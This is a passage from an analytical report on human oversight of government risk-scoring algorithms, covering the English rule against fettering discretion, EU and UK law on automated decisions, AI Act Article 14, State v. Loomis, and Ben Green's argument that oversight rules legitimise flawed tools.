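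Professionals at work also use information that the model lacks. Lee and colleagues describe a randomised trial of a student-advising tool at Georgia State University, in which researchers estimated that advisers had plausibly relied on information from outside the algorithm in about two-thirds of their interventions. An experiment that shows every participant the same short profile cannot capture this behaviour.

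Few experiments last long enough to show what happens once a tool becomes routine. A participant assesses 26 meals or 40 defendants in one or two sittings, whereas a screener may use the same score for years, long enough to stop reading it, learn its tendencies or forget how she decided without it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) classifies studies by whether they measured effects that change as the same person keeps using an algorithm.

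Repeated use also complicates field trials. In the larger Colorado county, the same workers discussed some families with a score and others without one. If seeing scores taught them to ask what had changed in a family, they could have asked the same question about the control families, and the trial would have understated the tool's effect. Assigning whole offices to one condition for several months would avoid this, but an agency would need many offices to separate the effect of the screen from differences between the offices.

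## Legal rules that keep the officer in charge of the decision

Experiments have not established how much officers rely on a score after years of use, but several legal systems already require the officer, not the tool, to make the decision. Some of these rules are much older than risk scores, and others directly regulate the tool's design.

### English law: policies that leave room for exceptions

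When Parliament gives an English public body a choice, the body may not fetter its discretion, which means binding itself in advance to one answer. It also may not let somebody without the legal power make the choice. The House of Lords, then the highest court, decided the leading case on fettering, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, in 1970. The ministry could pay grants towards industrial equipment but refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The judges upheld the refusal because a ministry with many applicants may adopt a policy as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

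On this reasoning, an English agency could attach a default action to a high score, as Allegheny County does, if its staff seriously considered requests for an exception. It could not tell staff to treat the score as final.

Oswald (2018), in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, applies these rules to algorithmic advice. If staff rely unthinkingly on a tool their own agency built, the agency may be fettering its discretion. If an outside company built or runs the tool, the agency may be unlawfully delegating the decision. She considers both more likely when the output is a blunt label such as "high" and officers cannot see how the tool reached it.

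Oswald's main example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham Constabulary in north-east England built to help its custody officers decide which offenders to offer a programme that tackles problems such as addiction, instead of sending them to court. HART forecast serious offending using only Durham's own records. If it rated a man low risk, but the officer knew that a neighbouring force had recently arrested him for a stabbing, the officer had a relevant fact that the model lacked. Oswald argues that the law must allow officers to use such facts, and that their employers must expect them to do so and to record how. Adding more data would not remove this need, since there will always be someone with a relevant circumstance that the designers had not thought of.

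*Information Law and Automated Governance* (Sales, 2023), a speech by a UK Supreme Court judge, cites research that HART forecast better than the officers, which is a possible objection to leaving the decision to them. Oswald accepts that statistical methods generally predict better than people given the same facts, but the officer has to judge whether she and the tool have the same facts. She must also check that the forecast addresses the question in the statute. After charging someone, for example, the police must normally release him unless the custody officer has reasonable grounds to believe that detention is necessary for a purpose such as preventing an offence. A high chance of reoffending is relevant but doesn't settle whether detention is necessary, since bail conditions might be enough.

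Lawyers and statisticians also mean different things by "relevant". The criminologist Richard Berk has written that a model could include shoe size if it helped predict reoffending. An English court can strike down a decision based on irrelevant considerations, however well they predict. Oswald therefore wants each input to have a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, though she expects courts to give agencies considerable latitude.

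When an authority has to give reasons, those reasons must leave no substantial doubt about why it made its decision. Using an algorithm does not lower that standard. An officer who sees only the word "high" has little to put in those reasons. She needs to know which event the tool predicts and which facts led to the result.

The fettering rule has two weaknesses as a safeguard. A claimant has to show that the officer did not really exercise judgement, which is seldom clear from a single case file. The rule also protects only the discretion that the legislature has granted. If Parliament enacted a one-way override like Spain's, officers who followed it would not be fettering their discretion, but if a police force adopted the same override as its own policy, a court could ask whether the force was ever willing to consider arguments for lowering a risk level.

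### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that legislation authorises with suitable safeguards. A separate directive places similar limits on criminal law enforcement. Read literally, Article 22 seems easy to avoid, because an officer who clicks "accept" has taken part in the decision.

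In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered the case of a woman who was refused a bank loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but not the weights behind it, and said that its clients made the decisions. The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the score played a "determining role" in what the bank did. Otherwise, nobody would have owed the woman an explanation, because SCHUFA could say that it had not decided, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

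The ruling depends on how banks used the score. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of this finding. The same score could therefore count as a decision in one agency and only as advice in another.

Suppose two call screeners each handle 100 reports, of which the tool rates ten high and 90 low. Both follow the score in 95 cases. In the other five, the first screener closes high-scoring reports, while the second investigates low-scoring ones.

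| | First screener | Second screener |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match the score | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| High scores that lead to an investigation | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Low scores that lead to an investigation | 0 of 90 | 5 of 90 |

Only the second screener treats a family with a high score as the bank treats an applicant with an unfavourable one. A court applying the SCHUFA ruling should therefore ask what happens after an unfavourable score, because the overall agreement rate does not show this.

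The score may not determine even the second screener's decisions. The court referred to a third party that "draws strongly" on the score, so the score has to influence the outcome. If she had read the files first and noted "investigate" for nine of the ten families, the score could have determined at most one of the ten investigations. An agency can show whether the score influenced her decisions only if its software stores her provisional view before displaying the score, or if it can compare her decisions with those of colleagues who work without a score.

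The judgment does not set a percentage limit on how often officers can agree with the tool. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that some official guidance treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the tool too often. A fixed limit would be a poor test because it would count against a very accurate tool, and an agency could meet it by having staff override the tool at random. A high rate of agreement is better treated as a reason to examine a sample of files.

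It is also less certain that the ruling covers an agency that calculates its own score. The judges worried about a gap in protection between two organisations, and a single agency cannot blame another for being unable to explain the score. But its officers may draw just as strongly on the score, and Austrian courts have had to consider that question for their employment service's own model. If the score counts as a decision, the agency needs legislation that authorises it and provides safeguards, including human intervention and a chance to contest the result. Without such legislation, the agency has to change how its officers work.

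In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court ruled on what explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in an intelligible form, which procedure and principles were actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be. If a company claims the details are a trade secret, it must give them to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

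A public agency that buys a score should therefore make sure the supplier can explain individual results. The kind of explanation the court suggested would also help the officer.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or likely behaviour.

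The definition is now harder to meet, but the consequences of not meeting it are milder. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that the law has moved from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system of safeguards, which applies to decisions made since 5 February 2026. The person affected must receive information about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Child-protection files often contain such data, but many other public decisions do not need it.

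An agency could therefore stop trying to make its officers' review meaningful, accept that its decisions are automated and offer a human review to those who complain. Green criticises this kind of review because people have to seek help after the harm has begun, and many lack the knowledge or means to do so. Even where data protection law allows automated decisions, the older rules on discretion still prevent a body that has to consider each case from leaving that task to software.

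Police forces come under separate sections of the Data Protection Act, headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). These apply the same test, but only to decisions with adverse effects. A force may omit the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, as long as it promptly reconsiders the decision with meaningful human involvement. The 2025 Act requires much less of the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An opportunity that nobody ever uses might therefore be enough to keep a decision out of that category.

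The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, explained the general test in new draft guidance. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person whose involvement is meaningful should:

- review the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
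- take into account the relevant data and factors.

The British guidance requires a person to review the result in every decision, so spot checks are not enough, and the organisation should record how the person was involved. Building the system or merely entering data doesn't count as involvement in a particular decision. Excluding data entry is reasonable for a clerk who types in a date of birth, but less so where entering data requires judgement, as when a Spanish officer grades an attack as mild or very serious and the computer adds up the answers. That officer influences the result, but under the British guidance she would also have to review it.

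The guidance does not set a maximum caseload or a minimum time per case. An officer with 80 files may have the authority to change every result but no chance to use it. In a separate document, *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO asks whether a person can exercise "real influence" before the decision takes effect, and has the competence as well as the authority to alter it. That question can cover workload. It can also cover the design of tools such as the Home Office's IPIC, which requires officials to explain themselves only when they reject its recommendation.

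The Act lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on which kinds of case involve a human meaningfully. These could settle some of the doubts, but they could also undo much of the test if they count minimal involvement as meaningful. The ICO's consultation on its draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026 (Freeths, *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*). The draft *ADM impact assessment* (ICO, 2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

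The regulator's earlier advice was more specific about design. In 2019 the ICO warned that either automation bias or a system that people cannot interpret could turn a formally human decision into an automated one. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) reports the ICO's advice that designers should decide from the start which factors the system will consider and which the reviewer will add, and that the reviewer should have access to information the system does not use. The larger Colorado county's tool divided the work this way by leaving the caller's allegation for staff to consider.

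### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR in regulating how designers build the tool. Its strictest duties apply to listed high-risk uses, including judging eligibility for public benefits and services and assessing whether someone is likely to reoffend or become a victim of crime. An amending law has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it may not cover a tool with a fixed formula, such as VioGén.

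Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and should match the risks and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to take, or do both. Article 14(4) lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do.

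| Clause | The overseer must be able to | A design that would help |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect faults | A list of inputs and omissions, and a warning when records fail to load |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | A provisional judgement before the score appears |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | A named event, a period and a probability |
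| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An override that works in both directions and takes little effort |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene in the system or stop it | A way to suspend a faulty tool at once |

The clause on automation bias is the weakest of the five because it requires only awareness of the bias. The students in the NASA experiment knew that their monitor could fail, but most still followed its wrong instructions. A provider could satisfy the clause's wording with an on-screen warning, although the first paragraph requires effective oversight, which supports a stronger reading.

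Clause (d) gives the overseer the power to disregard the output but does not address how hard that power may be to use. If an override needs two forms and a supervisor's signature, she can still formally disregard the output. The clause would be hard to reconcile with an override that can only raise the score, though the Act qualifies all five clauses with the words "as appropriate and proportionate".

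The fifth paragraph sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, but not for risk scores. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have checked it separately, though legislation can exempt police and border authorities.

Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but the Act doesn't specify this. Deployers must also tell people when they use such a system to help make decisions about them. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use and to describe their arrangements for human oversight. They do not have to test whether officers can spot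 the tool's mistakes.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people who suffer a significant adverse effect from a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. They have this right even if an officer made the decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR does not give them this right if the officer's involvement was genuine. To answer truthfully, the agency has to know what the score changed. It can find this out if it records the officer's view before and after seeing the score, but not if it logs only a score of 17 and the word "investigate".

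### Wisconsin's written warnings

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on warnings instead of a particular interface. Eric Loomis objected that the judge who sentenced him had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The court allowed such scores but required the report that a judge receives before sentencing to carry written cautions:

- The company treats the way COMPAS weighs its factors as a trade secret.
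- The scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

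A judge also may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence.

The second caution corrects a real misunderstanding, and the judge learns from the fifth that the tool may not fit the question she is deciding. The third is harder to use. If a Black defendant scores 8 out of 10, a judge who reads that the tool may be biased does not learn whether to keep the score at 8 or treat it as a 7 or a 5. She may ignore the warning, or use it to justify whatever she already preferred.

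Green sees a contradiction in the ruling. The court praised risk scores for improving sentences, yet upheld this sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. If a score may never change an outcome, there is no reason to show it to the judge. The contradiction is less complete than he suggests, since the ruling allows judges to consider scores when they set the conditions of supervision or divert low-risk offenders from prison. But a judge who has seen the score cannot easily ignore it when deciding the length of the sentence.

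### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the pretrial experiments with Chen, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for meaningful involvement. Green argues that all three approaches fail. His argument runs as follows:

1. Oversight rules let governments use error-prone or inflexible algorithms on the condition that a person supervises each decision.
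2. That condition protects people only if the supervisor can recognise bad outputs and give proper weight to facts that the algorithm leaves out.
3. Most of the evidence shows that people cannot do either reliably.
4. The rules therefore do not provide the protection they promise.
5. They nevertheless reassure the public and shift blame from the leaders who chose the tool to the officers who use it.
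6. They therefore make flawed tools look legitimate without repairing them.

On the third premise, he cites research on automation bias, harmful overrides and explanations that make wrong advice more convincing. In one study of live facial recognition in London, police judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate. He adds that the task itself may be unreasonable, because agencies adopt algorithms on the grounds that the algorithms predict better than staff, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions.

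In one case behind the fifth premise, Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green doesn't excuse the detectives, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose the system. He also sees a double standard in the Austrian employment service's defence of its model, which it praised as precise but described as only a "second opinion".

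Under his alternative, an agency would have to publish a written justification for using an algorithm and win approval from the public or an elected body before using it. The justification would first address whether the use is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, as he believes police facial recognition is. It would then weigh how much discretion the decision requires against how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can handle most of the decision. In all other cases, people should decide alone unless evidence shows that the algorithm helps them.

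That evidence would come from experiments before deployment, first with ordinary volunteers and then with practitioners. An agency could adopt the tool only if the experiments showed that it improved decisions and that people could oversee it as expected. The agency would then keep monitoring how staff used the tool. Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires "effective" oversight, comes closer to this idea than older rules did, but the Act does not explicitly require that officers and tool be tested together.

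### How field trials change the argument

The third premise is too strong if it means that officers cannot improve on a tool. The Dane County judges predicted some kinds of misconduct better than the pretrial tool would have alone, and children in the larger Colorado county seem to have come to less harm when teams could see a score. Much of Green's experimental evidence comes from volunteers who had little or no information that the algorithm lacked.

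These trials support only the premise that officers' ability to correct a tool varies too much for lawmakers to take it for granted. They do not show that officers are good at this task, which oversight rules assign to them. The Colorado tool made no recommendation for staff to approve or reject, so staff may have benefited from a summary of the family's past without ever detecting a faulty score. In Dane County, seeing the tool's advice did not significantly reduce errors, and most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their tool when they overrode it.

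That still supports much of his argument. A legislator who writes "a human shall make the final decision" does not know whether the officers will resemble the Colorado teams or the bail judges. Positive trials are therefore a reason to be less pessimistic than he is, but they also strengthen his case for testing, because they are the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce.

They also show a problem with the order of his tests. A laboratory experiment before deployment could not have measured whether real children later went to hospital. If its participants saw only the model's inputs, it would also have missed the main thing the Colorado staff could add. Strictly requiring laboratory proof could therefore block a useful tool. A small randomised pilot, with a control group and a fixed end date, would provide better evidence, though an unproven tool would then influence decisions about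 some families.

The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad tools is also empirical, and it rests mostly on individual cases. Some cases are evidence against it. Austria's data protection authority prohibited the employment service's model even though an adviser had the last word, and in the SCHUFA ruling the court did not treat the bank's formal power to decide as conclusive. How much a human in the loop protects an agency depends on whether courts and regulators examine what that person actually does.

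Oversight rules also serve purposes other than accuracy. English law requires the authorised official to consider a person's circumstances even if a computer is proven to be right more often, and a named official can explain her reasons to a court. Green considers some tools unjust even when they are accurate. Perfect oversight would not answer that objection, because an officer who corrects every error in a surveillance system makes the surveillance more effective.
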